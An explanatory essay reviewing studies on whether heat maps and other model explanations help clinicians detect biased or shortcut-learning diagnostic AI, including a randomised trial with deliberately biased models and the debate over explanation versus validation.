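A doctor who sees a model's explanation has to make a decision about a patient rather than audit the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states.

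Each clinician received nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, to establish the clinician's usual accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. According to MDedge, the ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction.

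The researchers built biases into the models, based on age, body mass index or the appearance of the image. One model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*), and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Another predicted heart failure in overweight people, and one of the researchers told Axios that its maps highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). By contrast, Michigan Engineering shows a map for a patient with pneumonia that highlights clinically relevant parts of the lung.

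Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

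Each clinician made nine assessments, three for each of three cases, so the biased model caused about one additional mistake per clinician. Heat maps reduced the loss in accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study can't rule out that they were partly useful or slightly harmful. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model and heat maps than without the model.

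These figures measure clinicians' diagnoses, not whether they noticed the bias. A clinician could have found the heat map odd and still been swayed by the prediction. Clinicians would also need several steps of reasoning to conclude from highlighted ribs that a model is using age. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said in the university's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

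Online cases leave out much of ordinary practice. The clinicians could not examine the patient, order another test or learn over several weeks that a model tended to be wrong about the elderly. They also faced no time pressure from other patients, though such pressure might have made them check less. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a more realistic setting to study safe and unsafe AI recommendations. Physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, while an experimenter played the nurse and asked for prescriptions.

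### When explanations help some clinicians and hurt others

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each person judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others she has seen at 30 weeks.

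The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate (p = 0.008) and then to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Some participants improved when they saw explanations and others got worse. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between that opinion and the change in error), but a hospital couldn't use this to decide in advance who should see explanations.

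The Oxford team did not plant a shortcut, and the model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. In the Michigan experiment, clinicians had to resist the biased model to do well. An explanation that merely made people more likely to follow the model would therefore have looked helpful in Oxford and harmful in Michigan. For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which meant relying on the model when it was more accurate than the participant and not relying on it when it was less accurate. Participants did this for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that was not significant. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

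A larger test of heat maps had a similar result to the Oxford one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The test did not repeat the Michigan experiment, in which the model was deliberately wrong.

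Newer kinds of explanation might do better, but there is little evidence from clinicians. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 118 people who were not medical experts compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map. The counterfactuals scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction, though greater trust is a benefit only if the model is reliable.

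In a 2026 study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers kept the model's recommended dose in ten cases but shuffled the reasons for it without telling the clinicians. This design could separate trust in the explanation from trust in the prediction. If clinicians respond to shuffled reasons as they do to real ones, they are not using the reasons to check the model.

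### The dispute over explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of individual predictions cannot assure a doctor that a model is right about a particular patient. They wanted developers to rely instead on "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted in Nicolson et al.).

The Michigan results support the first half of this argument. The heat maps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong evidence, but clinicians still did much worse than without the model. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found also mean that a doctor who learned to distrust any map with a highlighted tag would sometimes reject a sound model. These problems matter for regulation because guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

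Validation would probably have exposed the Michigan models more reliably than heat maps. A developer who tested the age-biased model on people over 80 without pneumonia would have seen its false predictions. But validation can also miss some shortcuts, such as one that also works at the test hospital. Researchers found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records by reading a model's rules and graphs, not from its test scores.

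Defenders of explanation tools have engineers in mind as the users. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) notes that engineers typically want explanations for debugging, while clinicians care about whether the output is clinically relevant. It gives the example of a model that predicted death in intensive care from many variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The model's predictions could go wrong if the pattern of these visits changed, and someone away from the bedside can recognise that risk by reading a list of predictors.

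A developer can also look at many cases, because a shortcut is a property of the whole model. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on a watermark usually mean that it does so in any image containing one, which a single heat map can't establish. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), researchers looked for catheters and other confounding features in generated chest X-rays, then found the same features in a large proportion of the real ones. This confirmed that the features were in the data, but not that any diagnosis depended on them. The skin-lesion team tested the effect on predictions directly by recolouring real photographs and measuring how the predictions changed.

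Adebayo and colleagues' results only partly count against the defenders. Their test of an unsuspected signal used images without the signal, but a developer looking through the training data would see the tag on every X-ray from the chosen stage. False alarms are also less of a problem for a developer than for a doctor, because the developer can erase the tag and run the model again. The blur is a more serious problem because the heat maps did not highlight it even in images that contained it, so a developer would have had no reason to begin an experiment.

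Critics also worry that explanations could do harm by making a bad prediction more convincing, and *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* raises this concern about radiologists. The evidence is mixed. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant selection in which explanations of incorrect predictions led to worse treatment decisions. In their own study, explanations raised confidence slightly (from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale) but did not significantly change reliance. In the Michigan study, clinicians with heat maps did no worse on average than those without.

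The claim that explanation tools help developers still needs a direct test. The 200 people who judged the dog-breed classifiers could only look at explanations and give a rating. In a fairer test, all the developers would get a medical model with an undisclosed shortcut, the model's training data, and time to run experiments, but only half would get the explanation tools.
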